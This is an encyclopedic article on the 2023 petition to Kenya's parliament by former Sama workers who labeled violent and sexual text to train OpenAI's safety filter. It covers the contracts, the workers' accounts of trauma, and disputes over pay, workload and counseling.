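# The 2023 petition to Kenya's parliament by workers who labeled data for OpenAI

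## The labeling work for OpenAI and how it became public

In July 2023 four former employees of Sama, an American outsourcing firm, petitioned Kenya's National Assembly over work they had done in Nairobi for OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. They and their colleagues had read violent and sexual passages and labeled each one by category, and OpenAI had used these labels to train a filter that it later built into ChatGPT. The four wanted parliament to investigate Sama and similar firms, and to pass a law on outsourcing harmful technology work, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*.

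The petitioners were Richard Mwaura Mathenge, Mophat Okinyi, Alex Mwaura Kairu and Bill Mulinya. Sama's Kenyan company, Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, had given them temporary contracts, according to Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content*. They made a public petition under Article 119 of the constitution, which allows any person in Kenya to petition parliament.

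Data labeling means marking examples by category so that a machine-learning system can learn to recognize the categories. The people who did this work for OpenAI were labelers, though many press reports call them content moderators, a term that properly refers to workers who review social media posts. Sama had both labelers and moderators in Nairobi, and its trouble over the moderators is relevant to how the labelers' project ended.

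### How labeled text becomes a safety filter

OpenAI needed the labels because GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, learned to write from hundreds of billions of words of internet text and reproduced the violence, sexism and racism in it. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), the TIME magazine investigation that made the Kenyan project public, estimated that cleaning the text by hand would take decades, even for a team of hundreds.

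OpenAI was trying to sell its models more widely and wanted a moderation filter for them, the reporter Karen Hao explained in Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. Other companies' chatbots had already gone wrong. Microsoft withdrew its bot Tay in 2016, days after launch, because it had begun to post abuse, according to The Wall Street Journal's podcast with Hao, *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023).

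A safety filter of this kind is a second, lightweight model that only classifies text. To build one, OpenAI researchers collected passages, some from the uglier parts of the web and some generated by AI systems, reviewed them and sent them to Sama in batches. A labeler read each passage and assigned it a category. OpenAI then trained a classifier on the labeled passages. During training, the model predicts a category for a passage, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the human label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction more accurate. After enough examples, the classifier can score text that was not in its training data. It can check ChatGPT's replies and catch violent or abusive ones before anyone reads them. It can also search a large collection of training text for passages to remove before the next model is trained.

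*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), by the OpenAI researchers Markov, Zhang and colleagues, gives the fullest technical account. It thanks unnamed "data workers" and refers only to "data vendors", so it documents OpenAI's method in this period rather than the Sama project specifically. The labeling scheme has five broad categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some are graded by severity. Violence, for instance, ranges from neutral description in context, which the filter should allow, to threats and then to extremely graphic scenes. The finished classifier gives each passage eight scores, one for each broad category and one for each of the three most serious subcategories.

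An experiment in the same paper shows how badly the filter worked until people had labeled the kind of text it would meet in use. The researchers first trained the filter on about 90,000 examples from public sources and 69,000 artificial ones, then added 60,000 labeled passages from the real traffic of OpenAI's customers. On a measure where 1 is perfect detection, the score for self-harm rose from 0.086 to 0.621 and the score for hateful text from 0.551 to 0.843. Some of the earlier examples also had human labels, so the experiment doesn't compare training with and without human labels.

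Ordinary traffic contains little of the text such a filter has to learn from. When Markov and colleagues drew passages at random, only 3.4 percent received any undesired label. They therefore used an existing version of the classifier to select passages for labeling, favoring those it rated as likely undesirable or could not classify confidently, and the share rose to about 40 percent. This method greatly reduces the amount of labeling needed, but it also exposes labelers to disturbing text far more often than random sampling would.

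The work also required judgment. In early March 2022, a Sama employee had to label a piece of fiction that began with a clearly nonconsensual sexual act and later became ambiguous about consent. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The documents Perrigo saw contain no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. The method needs people to decide such cases because the classifier can only copy distinctions that somebody has already drawn, and here the category's definition didn't settle the question. Markov and colleagues describe regularly reviewing borderline cases and then rewriting the instructions with more examples. They also audited small samples in each category and retrained annotators whose labels were wrong.

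### Sama and its Facebook contract

Sama has its headquarters in San Francisco and employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data for clients that have included Google, Meta and Microsoft. It was called Samasource until early 2021, when it shortened its name as part of a change from non-profit organization to business. Sama calls itself an "ethical AI" company. The phrase refers to impact sourcing, the practice of giving outsourced work to disadvantaged people to reduce poverty. By its own count in March 2022, Sama's work had helped lift more than 59,000 people out of poverty (*Facebook's contractor's response to allegations of low pay & poor working conditions*, 2022).

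This reputation helped Sama win work from OpenAI, which said in a statement to TheWrap for *He Helped Train ChatGPT* that Sama's commitment to good practice was one of its reasons for first hiring the firm. However, *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023), which drew on fieldwork at three Sama centres in Kenya and Uganda and follow-up online interviews, reported "alarming accounts of low wages" among other problems.

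Facebook (now Meta) first hired Sama in 2017 to label data, according to a news report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* page. By 2019 the Nairobi office was also moderating Facebook posts from across sub-Saharan Africa. In *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, Perrigo (2022) reported that nearly 200 young people from across the continent watched videos of killings and sexual abuse to take them down, and that some earned as little as $1.50 an hour. He also reported that Sama fired Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, in August 2019 after he organized colleagues to threaten a strike. Sama denied that any strike had taken place and said it had dismissed three employees for breaking workplace rules.

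TIME published that story on 14 February 2022. Two weeks later, Sama told its Facebook moderators that it would raise their pay by 30 to 50 percent, as Perrigo (2022) reported in *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise*.

### TIME's investigation of the OpenAI contracts

In an interview with CJR, *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), Perrigo said he learned that OpenAI had also been a Sama client only after the Facebook story appeared. He was still reporting when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot had more than a million users within a week, which made a minor contract from the previous year part of the history of a famous product.

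TIME published the results on 18 January 2023. Perrigo had reviewed hundreds of pages of internal Sama and OpenAI documents, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project. They spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. The story's claims about contract terms and bills are hard to dispute because they are based on the documents. Its claims about what the work was like and what managers told staff come mostly from the four employees, about one in nine of the labelers by TIME's count.

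The documents showed that OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, for labeling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI began sending text in November 2021 and eventually sent tens of thousands of passages. Sama split around three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject. The Wall Street Journal later put the number of workers at about 50. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, several times what any labeler took home. Mulinya's team had previously marked up roads, trees and traffic signs in photographs, and at first he and Kairu did not know that the new client was OpenAI.

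An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to TIME that Sama employees in Kenya had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which was eventually built into ChatGPT, and that their work had also helped the company remove toxic material from training data. OpenAI does not disclose which outsourcing firms it uses, and TIME could not establish whether others had labeled text for the same tool, so it is unknown how much of the tool depended on the Kenyan workers' labels.

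### The image pilot and the end of the work

The text project was due to run for a year but lasted about five months. In February 2022, while it was under way, Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. The images seem unrelated to ChatGPT. OpenAI, which also makes image generators, did not specify their purpose but said that labeling harmful images was "a necessary step" toward safer tools. According to a billing document that Perrigo reviewed, Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images and OpenAI paid $787.50, about 56 cents each. The document listed some of them under a category that OpenAI used for child sexual abuse, images of which are illegal under US law.

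Sama said that the agreement for the pilot did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" naming illegal categories after work had started. Sama's East African staff alerted its executives, who stopped the pilot and gave notice that Sama would cancel all its other work for OpenAI. Sama also said that its staff who dealt with OpenAI had failed to vet the request properly, and it dismissed some people after a review.

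OpenAI called it a miscommunication. It said that it had never intended Sama to collect images in the illegal category, that it had told Sama so as soon as Sama reported the attempt, and that it had not opened the files. In its first statement to TIME, OpenAI confirmed that the 1,400 images included some in that category, but in its second it said it could not confirm this because nobody had looked. The first statement may have only repeated the labels on the delivery. The billing document also records only how the images were categorized, not what they showed. The additional instructions would do much to show who asked for what, but TIME's story has only Sama's description of them.

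Workers heard a different reason for the cancellation. Four Sama employees told Perrigo their managers had said the cause was his 14 February story about Facebook. On 17 February, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior executives on Slack: "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." Other internal messages show how worried the company was about publicity. A Lufthansa subsidiary wanted evidence of its dealings with Sama removed from Sama's website, and Sama removed it.

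Gonzalez's message shows that the decision came no later than 17 February, but the line TIME quoted gives no reason for it. The image pilot also took place in February, so the timing fits either explanation, and both may be true. Sama was already in the news for what it showed its moderators, which gave it more reason to be alarmed by a request involving illegal images. The Facebook story can hardly be the whole explanation, because Sama kept the Facebook contract, which covered the work the story had criticized, for another year.

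Sama's later statements make the reason for the cancellation even less clear. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal in July 2023 that the cause was a dispute with OpenAI over a related project, which agrees with the account of the image pilot. But in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a Sama spokesperson said the company had cancelled "to focus on our core competency of computer vision data annotation solutions". This is the least convincing of the reasons given, because Sama continued to moderate Facebook posts, which was no closer to that core competency than labeling text was.

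The labelers learned of the decision in late February, at a meeting with Sama's human resources staff. One of them recalled hearing that Sama did not want to expose its employees to such content again. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," the worker told Perrigo. Sama moved most of the three dozen to lower-paid work without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content. The rest lost their jobs. Sama delivered its last batch of labels in March 2022, eight months early, and OpenAI never paid the full $200,000. OpenAI put the total value of its contracts with Sama at about $150,000. Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya stayed at Sama in other roles until the end of 2022.

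Sama gave up the rest of its work with disturbing material in 2023. On 10 January, eight days before TIME's story on OpenAI, it announced that it would stop both content moderation and language work in March. The decision ended a Facebook contract worth $3.9 million in 2022, TIME reported. Motaung was suing both Sama and Meta in a Kenyan court at the time. Sama blamed the economic climate and said that about 3 percent of its staff would lose their jobs. TIME reported about 200 job losses in Nairobi, while Privacy International's *Kenyan content moderators sue over working conditions* gives the figure as 260. The last moderation contract ended on 31 March 2023, according to Sama's *Ethical AI* page, which also put moderation at less than 4 percent of the company's business. Sama kept its image-labeling business, but cut more than 1,000 jobs from it in 2026 after Meta ended a contract.

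## What the workers told parliament and the press

The Wall Street Journal reported that the four petitioners filed on 11 July 2023, with a Kenyan lawyer and the backing of Foxglove, a British legal non-profit. Citizen Digital reported the filing on 12 July. Truthout quoted a lawyer it called Mercy Sumbi, who had announced the petition on Twitter. This was probably Mercy Mutemi of the Nairobi firm Nzili and Sumbi Advocates, who was already representing Daniel Motaung in his case against Sama and Meta.

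Of the four petitioners, Mathenge and Mulinya had led teams on the OpenAI project, Okinyi had been a quality analyst on Mathenge's team, and Kairu had worked on the violent passages. They petitioned on behalf of their colleagues as well as themselves, and some of their allegations fit the colleagues better.

### The argument of the petition

The petitioners first complained that they had not known what they were agreeing to. In a passage quoted by Citizen Digital, they wrote that their temporary contracts "did not describe sufficiently the nature of the job". Their careers partly support this. Sama hired Kairu in May 2021, six months before OpenAI's text began to arrive, and he recalled promises of training and career growth. Mulinya had answered a LinkedIn advertisement for a team leader. Mathenge started by labeling laser scans of streets for self-driving cars, and Sama moved him to the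 OpenAI work when that project finished. So these three could not have learned about the OpenAI work from the jobs they originally took. It is less clear what Sama told them when it moved them, or whether they could realistically have refused. Mathenge told TheWrap that in a developing country during the pandemic, getting work was "a blessing in itself".

The petitioners also listed the kinds of text they had read, including descriptions of sexual violence, child abuse, self-harm and murder. They said they had developed severe mental illnesses as a result, among them post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression, anxiety, paranoia and insomnia, and had received no psychosocial support.

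In interviews, two of the petitioners described the support differently than the petition did. Okinyi told The Wall Street Journal that counseling sessions lasted 30 minutes to an hour, but that the counselor asked him how his day had been and what his plans were. Mathenge told TheWrap that a counselor did eventually come, asked him his name and how he found the work, and seemed unqualified. Taken literally, the petition overstates the case. The interviews are easier to believe because both men described the same fault to different reporters. Their complaint is still serious, because someone who spends eight hours a day reading about child abuse needs more than small talk.

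The petitioners also said that the contract between OpenAI and Sama had ended abruptly and that Sama had sent them home when they were already ill. Nairobi News added that they had not been paid all they were owed. Some labelers lost their jobs in early 2022, but Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya stayed at Sama until the end of that year, so this part of the petition seems to describe their colleagues' experience more than their own.

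The petitioners used these grievances to make a general argument about outsourcing. They wrote that big American technology companies use it to "export harmful and dangerous work to Kenyan youth", who are poorly paid, get little care and can be dropped at any time. Outsourced workers also lack the protection that full-time employees have. In the OpenAI project, for example, OpenAI chose the text and received the labels, but Sama employed the people who read it and was responsible for their contracts, counseling and pay. OpenAI could stop being Sama's client without dismissing anybody.

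The four wanted the law to change, which helps to explain why they went to parliament. A lawsuit could have tested whether Sama had broken existing law. They had not sued either company when Nairobi News reported on the petition, although Citizen Digital described the papers as "court documents". They also wrote that their efforts to settle the matter with "the concerned parties" had failed.

### The demands

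Citizen Digital and Nairobi News both quoted or summarized the requests at the end of the petition. The petitioners asked the National Assembly to:

- investigate working conditions and operations at Sama and at other companies in Kenya that do content moderation and other AI work for big technology firms such as Meta, TikTok, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI;
- examine what the Ministry of Labour had done, or failed to do, to protect young Kenyans working for foreign technology companies through such firms;
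- recommend ways to end the exploitation, and propose withdrawing the licenses of companies that contribute to it;
- pass a law to regulate the outsourcing of harmful and dangerous technology work and protect the people who do it;
- amend the Employment Act 2007 to protect outsourced workers;
- amend the Occupational Health Act to make exposure to harmful content an occupational hazard;
- make any other appropriate recommendations.

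Neither outlet mentioned a demand for compensation. Most of the changes would have helped future workers, which fits what Okinyi told The Wall Street Journal about the wider campaign: "we are fighting for the entire generation to come and us as well."

The request about occupational hazards may be the most practical. Employers in Kenya already have a duty to provide a safe workplace, and the amendment would have made clear that this duty covers what workers have to read and watch. Musa Nyandusi, the labor ministry's secretary for occupational safety and health, acknowledged loopholes in the policy, as Wangari reported in *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions* (2024).

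The call to withdraw licenses is harder to reconcile with the rest of the petition. Closing an offending company would punish it, but its staff would also lose their jobs, as some of the labelers had when the OpenAI work ended. Mathenge doesn't seem to have wanted the industry to leave. He told Wangari that it was good to bring in investors who would employ young people, as long as the working conditions were right.

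### What the work did to them

Okinyi's account is the most detailed. He was 28 when The Wall Street Journal interviewed him. By the time the project began, he had met a woman who lived next door, married her within months and become devoted to her young daughter. He then joined the team that handled sexual content, much of it about children. He did not tell his wife what he was reading for fear of frightening her. He began avoiding the girl because she reminded him of the text, and he lost feeling for his wife. One evening his wife asked him to bring home fish for dinner. He bought three, one for each of them, but found that she and the girl had moved out. She told him that he had changed and that she no longer understood him.

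He told TheWrap that he had suffered from insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks, and was still struggling with trauma more than a year after the project ended. He said he was glad that ChatGPT had become famous, but "making it safe destroyed my family".

Kairu had always been outgoing, but began to avoid people. He had nightmares, and when he saw somebody holding a fork or a razor blade he pictured an injury. He was so afraid of waking up screaming that he asked his brother to stay with him at night. Mathenge spoke more about the people he supervised. He said he could tell that his team was not doing well because they grew withdrawn and lost interest in coming to work. A year later he told Wangari that when he came home and saw children running around, he wondered what it would mean if the passages had been about them. Kings Korodi, another former labeler, told her that he had dreamed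 about what he read, prayed to get over it and bought whatever antidepressants he could afford.

These are the workers' own accounts, and the articles cite no medical records. Okinyi's wife declined to comment to The Wall Street Journal, so only he has explained publicly why the marriage ended. But the accounts are similar in ways that fit the work. Okinyi, Mathenge and Korodi had all read about child abuse, and all three spoke of children. Kairu, who had read about violence, became afraid of sharp objects. Caroline Gichie, a clinical psychologist, told Wangari that seeing distressing content for many days can cause PTSD, though whether someone develops the full disorder depends partly on how they cope. The work plausibly made these men ill, but we can't tell from their accounts how many other labelers it affected.

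The Wall Street Journal reported that the passages were at first no more than two sentences long but grew to as many as six paragraphs, and that a worker might read hundreds a day. Mathenge recalled a target of 250 to 350 pages.

Mathenge nonetheless told TheWrap that he and his fellow workers were "very proud" of the result. Okinyi was proud too, but he told The Wall Street Journal that he kept asking himself whether his work had been "worth what I received in return". Mathenge said the pay was about $1 an hour, and sometimes less. Karen Hao, who interviewed Okinyi, put it at between about $1.50 and $3.75 an hour.

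### The vote to form a union

The petition came out of a wider movement. On 1 May 2023, more than 150 current and former outsourced workers for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met at a Nairobi hotel and voted to register an African Content Moderators Union, TIME reported. Motaung, the Facebook moderator Sama fired in 2019, traveled from South Africa to address them.

The labelers had to argue for their place in this movement. Social media moderators had been suing and organizing in Nairobi for some time, and reporters had been writing about their trauma for even longer. In a statement on the day of the vote, Mathenge said that the workers behind AI had been "treated as different and less than moderators", although their work was just as important and also dangerous. His case was good, because moderators and labelers may spend their days looking at the same kinds of abuse.

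Mulinya told The Wall Street Journal that the idea of a union came from talking with people at other companies. They found that they had similar experiences and decided to stop fighting alone. This may be why the petitioners asked for an investigation of the whole industry, not only Sama.

The complaints predate the campaign, since anonymous labelers in TIME's January investigation described low pay and disturbing text several months before the vote. The campaign itself could be seen as partly foreign, because Foxglove and Superrr Lab, a German non-profit, paid for the meeting, and Foxglove's funders include the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundation. Foreign help probably explains how four former employees, one of them unemployed, found a lawyer and an international audience.

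### Karen Hao's reporting

Hao, then a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, traveled to Nairobi in the first half of 2023 and interviewed Kairu, Mulinya and Okinyi. The newspaper released its first podcast about them on the day they filed the petition. TIME had relied on documents and anonymous workers, but Hao's interviewees spoke under their own names and in their own voices, as Mathenge and Okinyi had done for TheWrap in May.

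She also pointed out a limit to the protection they had helped build. OpenAI had developed ChatGPT mainly for English and did much of its safety work in that language. Kairu's native language is Swahili, and in 2023 a person using ChatGPT in Swahili was more likely to see the kinds of text he and his colleagues had worked to filter out.

A written article about the wider industry followed on 23 July. Two days later the newspaper released a second podcast with Hao, *The Human Toll of Making ChatGPT Safe for Users* (2023), about the quality analysts she had met in Kenya. The Asia Business Daily's *Worst Experience... Trauma from Grotesque Content, Another Harm of AI Popularity* reports that companies were by then spending tens of millions of dollars a year on human feedback about such content, and that OpenAI said more than 1,000 people did this work for it.

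Hao returned to the story in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), in a chapter called "Disaster Capitalism", the writer Naomi Klein's term for exploiting a crisis to impose harsh terms on people. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Hao traces OpenAI's need for a filter partly to an earlier scandal, in which a start-up's product built on GPT-3 had generated sexual text about children. Hao also reports that Okinyi's brother, a writer, lost his job to AI after ChatGPT came out.

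According to the book, Okinyi's quota was 15,000 pieces of content a month. That is about 700 per working day, or one every 40 seconds in an eight-hour shift, which is too fast for anyone to read six paragraphs closely. The quota was at least twice the target that Mathenge remembered. Okinyi's job as a quality analyst may explain some of the difference, since checking a label can take less time than choosing one.

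### The comparison with empire

Hao uses the Kenyan case to argue that AI companies resemble colonial empires. She told The Intercept (2026) about four main parallels: the companies take resources that are not theirs, such as writers' work and people's data; they exploit labor; they control research, and so what the public can learn about AI; and they justify their expansion as a mission to bring progress and defeat an evil rival. The labelers are among her main evidence that the companies exploit labor.

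Karen Hao made the moral argument most directly in a Democracy Now! interview, *Empire of AI*. She said the Kenyan workers and OpenAI's researchers all contributed to the same models, but the workers got a few dollars an hour and psychological injuries while the researchers got pay packages worth millions. In her view, no principle justifies the difference, which she called "the logic of empire."

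Hao rejects the idea that market conditions make the pay fair, though she would not dispute that they explain it. When The Wall Street Journal's podcast asked her why the work had gone to Kenya, she mentioned low wages, high unemployment, good internet connections and an educated workforce that speaks English because of colonization. An economist might defend the pay by saying that wages depend on what other nearby employers offer and on how rare a person's skills are. That defense is weaker for dangerous work than for ordinary work, because a wage can only compensate for a risk that the worker knew about when taking the job. The petitioners' first complaint was that Sama did not tell them what they would be reading. If that is true, their willingness to take the job is weak evidence that the terms were fair.

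Hao's wider case doesn't depend on workers being traumatized. She told Scientific American about Winnie, a worker on the Remotasks platform, whose tasks were not necessarily disturbing but came so unpredictably that she once waited months for one. When tasks arrived, she would work for 22 hours at a stretch to feed her children. Hao also interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who had arranged her life around Appen's labeling platform. Fuentes didn't mind the work itself but wanted fixed hours, a manager and health benefits. Better counseling would do little for either woman. The employee protections the petitioners demanded would help more, though a law written only for "harmful" work might not cover them.

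Reviewers have mostly accepted this part of the book. Hendrix noted in *Decolonizing the Future* (2025) that Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, called it "a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley". Bishop, who spent 17 years at Appen, wrote in *AI will kill us/save us* that she had worked in a different division from the one Hao describes, but that what she saw from a distance supported the claim that such companies treated workers as disposable.

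The best-known criticism of the book concerns water. In 2025, Andy Masley, who directs an effective altruism group in Washington, challenged several of its figures. Hao found that one comparison was wrong by a factor of 1,000 because a Chilean government document had used the wrong unit, and she corrected it. The mistake is a reason to check the book's other numbers, including Okinyi's monthly quota, but it does not affect the interviews in Nairobi. Three of the four petitioners had also told much of their story publicly two years before the book appeared.

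## OpenAI's and Sama's answers, and the disputed facts

OpenAI never denied that Sama's staff had read disturbing text for it, and argued that classifying such text is necessary to keep it out of training data and chatbot replies. A spokesperson told Perrigo that Sama managed the labelers' pay and mental health care, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets. OpenAI's "previous understanding" was that Sama offered wellness programs and one-to-one counseling, that workers could refuse any task without penalty, that their exposure to explicit content would have a limit, and that only specially trained people would handle sensitive information.

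OpenAI also told Kantrowitz (2023), for *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him*, which TheWrap also ran, that it believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour. It told The Wall Street Journal that it had not known how little of this reached them. OpenAI probably did not expect Sama to pass on the whole sum, since an outsourcing firm also has to pay for offices and managers. It is much more likely that nobody asked how much the workers received. OpenAI said that it had sought more information about working conditions, and that Sama then replied that it was leaving content moderation, an exit Sama announced in January 2023. If OpenAI meant that announcement, the labelers had probably been off the project for months before it asked.

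OpenAI's tone was warmer after the petition. In its July 2023 statement for ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*, it called the labeling "challenging work" and the workers' efforts "immensely valuable". It said people should do such work "humanely and willingly", and that it set and shared its own ethical and wellness standards for annotators. It did not respond to the petitioners' specific claims. The statement also fits a little awkwardly with OpenAI's earlier position, because a client with its own wellness standards has accepted some responsibility for how its suppliers treat people. It would help to know whether those standards already existed in November 2021.

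Sama said it paid almost double what other content moderation firms in East Africa paid, with full benefits and a pension, according to Condia's *Kenyan content moderators behind ChatGPT ask Parliament to probe Open AI*. It told Perrigo that the labelers could see licensed therapists at any time, and that the $12.50 covered all its costs, including infrastructure and the pay and benefits of labelers, quality analysts and team leaders. According to TechTarget's *Sama responds to AI data labeling criticism*, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, later blamed some of the criticized practices on OpenAI and argued that Sama had created decently paid jobs for people who would otherwise struggle to find them.

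This last argument has some merit. Grace Mutung'u, a digital rights researcher in Nairobi, said in an article excerpted by Longreads that young people from the city's informal settlements had described being hired by Sama as a dream come true. The work was less physically demanding than their parents' factory work and paid better. She added that this lasted until "the mental health issues started eating them up".

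### Pay

The published hourly figures measure different things:

| Sum per hour | What it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $1.32 to $1.44 | Take-home pay of agents, the most junior labelers | Payslips and interviews (Perrigo) |
| Up to $2 | Take-home pay of quality analysts who met all their targets | Payslips and interviews (Perrigo) |
| $1.46 to $3.74 | Take-home pay, roles not specified | Sama's statement to Perrigo |
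| About $1, sometimes less | Earnings of Mathenge and his colleagues | Mathenge's statement to Kantrowitz |
| $1.52 | Minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi | Perrigo |
| $12.50 | Billing rate | Contracts, confirmed by Sama (Perrigo) |

Perrigo's lowest figure, $1.32 an hour, is reasonable given the pay that three employees described to him. They said an agent's basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, about $170, and the bonus for explicit content was about $70, for a total of $240. Over 20 nine-hour shifts, or 180 hours, that comes to $1.33 an hour. An average month has nearly 22 working days, or 195 hours, which gives only $1.23, or about $1.38 if one of the nine hours was an unpaid break. Perrigo's figure leaves almost no room for tax, however, unless the salary and bonus were already close to net amounts. Agents who exceeded every target could reach $1.44 an hour, so their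 commission was worth only about $20 a month.

The same arithmetic may explain Mathenge's figure. Without the bonus, $170 over 180 hours is 94 cents an hour, which fits "about $1, sometimes less". Coda Story described another Kenyan outsourcing worker's salary of $180 a month as about a dollar an hour. Unpaid overtime would also lower the hourly rate. The Oxford-based Fairwork project studied Sama in 2023 and found that unpaid overtime was a major problem, with one worker reporting weeks of 60 hours or more (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023, *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023*). At 60 hours a week for four weeks, an agent's $240 comes to $1 an hour. However, Mathenge described a week of five nine-hour days, so the missing bonus is the more likely explanation. As a team leader, he probably earned more than an agent, and he may have been speaking mainly for his team.

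Sama's minimum is 14 cents an hour above Perrigo's, or about $25 a month. The larger disagreement is over the maximum. The highest-paid role in Perrigo's range is quality analyst, and Sama declined to tell him which roles earned close to $3.74. If Sama's range included team leaders, both ranges could be right. Sama also gave the same range for its moderators in Kenya in general, in the article excerpted by Longreads, so the figures may not be specific to the OpenAI project.

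The monthly pay Sama reported makes $3.74 an hour look even less typical. Sama told the news site Quartz that it paid between 26,600 and 40,000 shillings a month, or $210 to $323, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023). For 180 hours of work a month, that is $1.17 to $1.79 an hour, which is closer to TIME's range than to the hourly range Sama gave. Bonuses might account for some of the gap, but $3.74 an hour would be about $670 a month, more than twice the top of Sama's monthly range.

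Sama told Quartz that the pay was more than double Kenya's minimum wage and "well above the living wage". Kenya has no universal minimum, so the first claim depends on the job chosen for comparison. A monthly wage of 26,600 shillings is more than double the minimum only if that minimum is below 13,300 shillings. The bottom of Sama's hourly range is below the receptionist's minimum of $1.52 an hour, though Sama's figure is after tax and a legal minimum is normally before tax.

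The claim about a living wage is weaker. Cant and colleagues found that Sama used its living-wage recommendation only as a guideline, and that actual wages could be substantially lower. Sama promised to pay every employee at least that wage from September 2023, a raise of up to 15 percent for about 4,000 people. In a follow-up, Fairwork (2025) confirmed that Sama paid above the legal minimum, but found that its living-wage calculation left out the cost of feeding dependents. Sama's Kenyan salary floor, by then 30,805 shillings a month, was still below independent estimates that count dependents. Sama probably did use a recognized living-wage formula, as it told The Wall Street Journal, but its version produced a lower wage.

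The claim that OpenAI paid Sama "between six and nine times" what workers took home comes from dividing $12.50 by $2, which gives 6.25, and by $1.32, which gives about 9.5. Sama's stated pay range gives ratios from 3.3 to 8.6. These ratios are not profit margins, because Sama had overheads and, if it billed only for agents' hours, each $12.50 also had to cover a share of their supervisors' pay. Even so, 180 hours of an agent's work would have brought in $2,250, while the agent took home about $240. Raising that pay by half would have cost around 5 percent of the billing. The project's complete payroll, with job titles and hours, would show what people earned, and Sama's project accounts would show how much more it could have afforded to pay them.

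### Workload and the size of the team

Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. In *‘It’s destroyed me completely’* (Rowe, 2023), Okinyi said he read up to 700 a day. This agrees with the monthly quota in Hao's book, but Okinyi is the source for both figures.

The length of the passages probably explains much of the difference. They grew longer as the project went on, and Perrigo gives a range from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Reading 250 passages of 1,000 words in nine hours would take more than 460 words a minute, with no time to choose a label. A worker could manage 250 short passages, and a quality analyst checking other people's labels might manage 700 of two sentences each. Sama's figure of 70 could be a target from the later months, or a formal minimum that workers had to exceed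 to earn commission for speed. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* describes similar pressure among moderators, who could lose bonuses because of their metrics even when the content was hard to judge.

A rough calculation from the value of the work supports Sama's figure. OpenAI put that value at about $150,000. At $12.50 an hour, that pays for 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 nine-hour shifts. At 70 passages a shift, the labelers would have read about 93,000 passages, which fits the "tens of thousands" that OpenAI sent. At 150 to 250 a shift, the total would be 200,000 to 330,000. The calculation is not conclusive, because several people may have read the same passage, and quality analysts by definition reread passages that others had labeled. Sama's labeling software should have recorded how many passages each person completed each day.

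Perrigo counted around three dozen workers, while Rowe gives 51. Thirty-six people working full time would have used up the 12,000 hours in less than two months, and 51 people in about five weeks, yet the project lasted five months. Many of them may have joined late, left early or divided their time between projects, or Sama may not have billed OpenAI for everyone's hours. The explanation matters because it bears on how long each person was exposed to the text.

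The two counts of the team are easier to reconcile. Three dozen could be the number of workers assigned to the three text teams at one time, while 51 could be everyone who worked on the OpenAI account, including replacements and people on the short image pilot. A dated list of assignments would settle it. Quartz's figure of 200 workers is almost certainly wrong. It appears to confuse them with Sama's Facebook moderators, who numbered nearly 200, since the same article says the OpenAI workers watched videos, which was the moderators' job.

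### Warning and counseling

The petitioners said that their contracts did not describe the work properly, and told Rowe that nobody had adequately warned them how brutal the text would be. OpenAI's belief that workers could opt out does not resolve this complaint, because people can only refuse work if they know what it is and can afford to lose it. Sama must have known what the text was like when it offered the extra $70 for explicit content, and workers who accepted the bonus presumably knew at least that the material was explicit. The unresolved questions are when Sama told them and how much detail it gave. The employment contracts, the bonus letters and any briefing materials would show this if they are dated.

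Sama and the workers gave different accounts of the counseling. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said they were entitled to sessions, but that these were unhelpful and, because of pressure to be productive, rare. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama said it was "incorrect" that staff had only group sessions. It told Rowe that therapists were available around the clock and that medical benefits reimbursed visits to psychiatrists. Part of the disagreement may be that Sama offered these services but the production schedule kept workers from using them.

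Later evidence makes this more plausible. Workers told Fairwork that wellness sessions could fall outside their paid hours, and Sama changed its overtime policy only after Fairwork's researchers raised the problem. A labeler in 2022 may have faced a similar choice between seeing a counselor and meeting a target. Some of Sama's claims may also describe a later period. Sama advertised on-site professionals and a 24-hour hotline in a 2023 statement about its departing content moderators, a year after the OpenAI work ended. Counselors' licenses and anonymized appointment logs from the five months in question would show who was available and how often labelers saw them.

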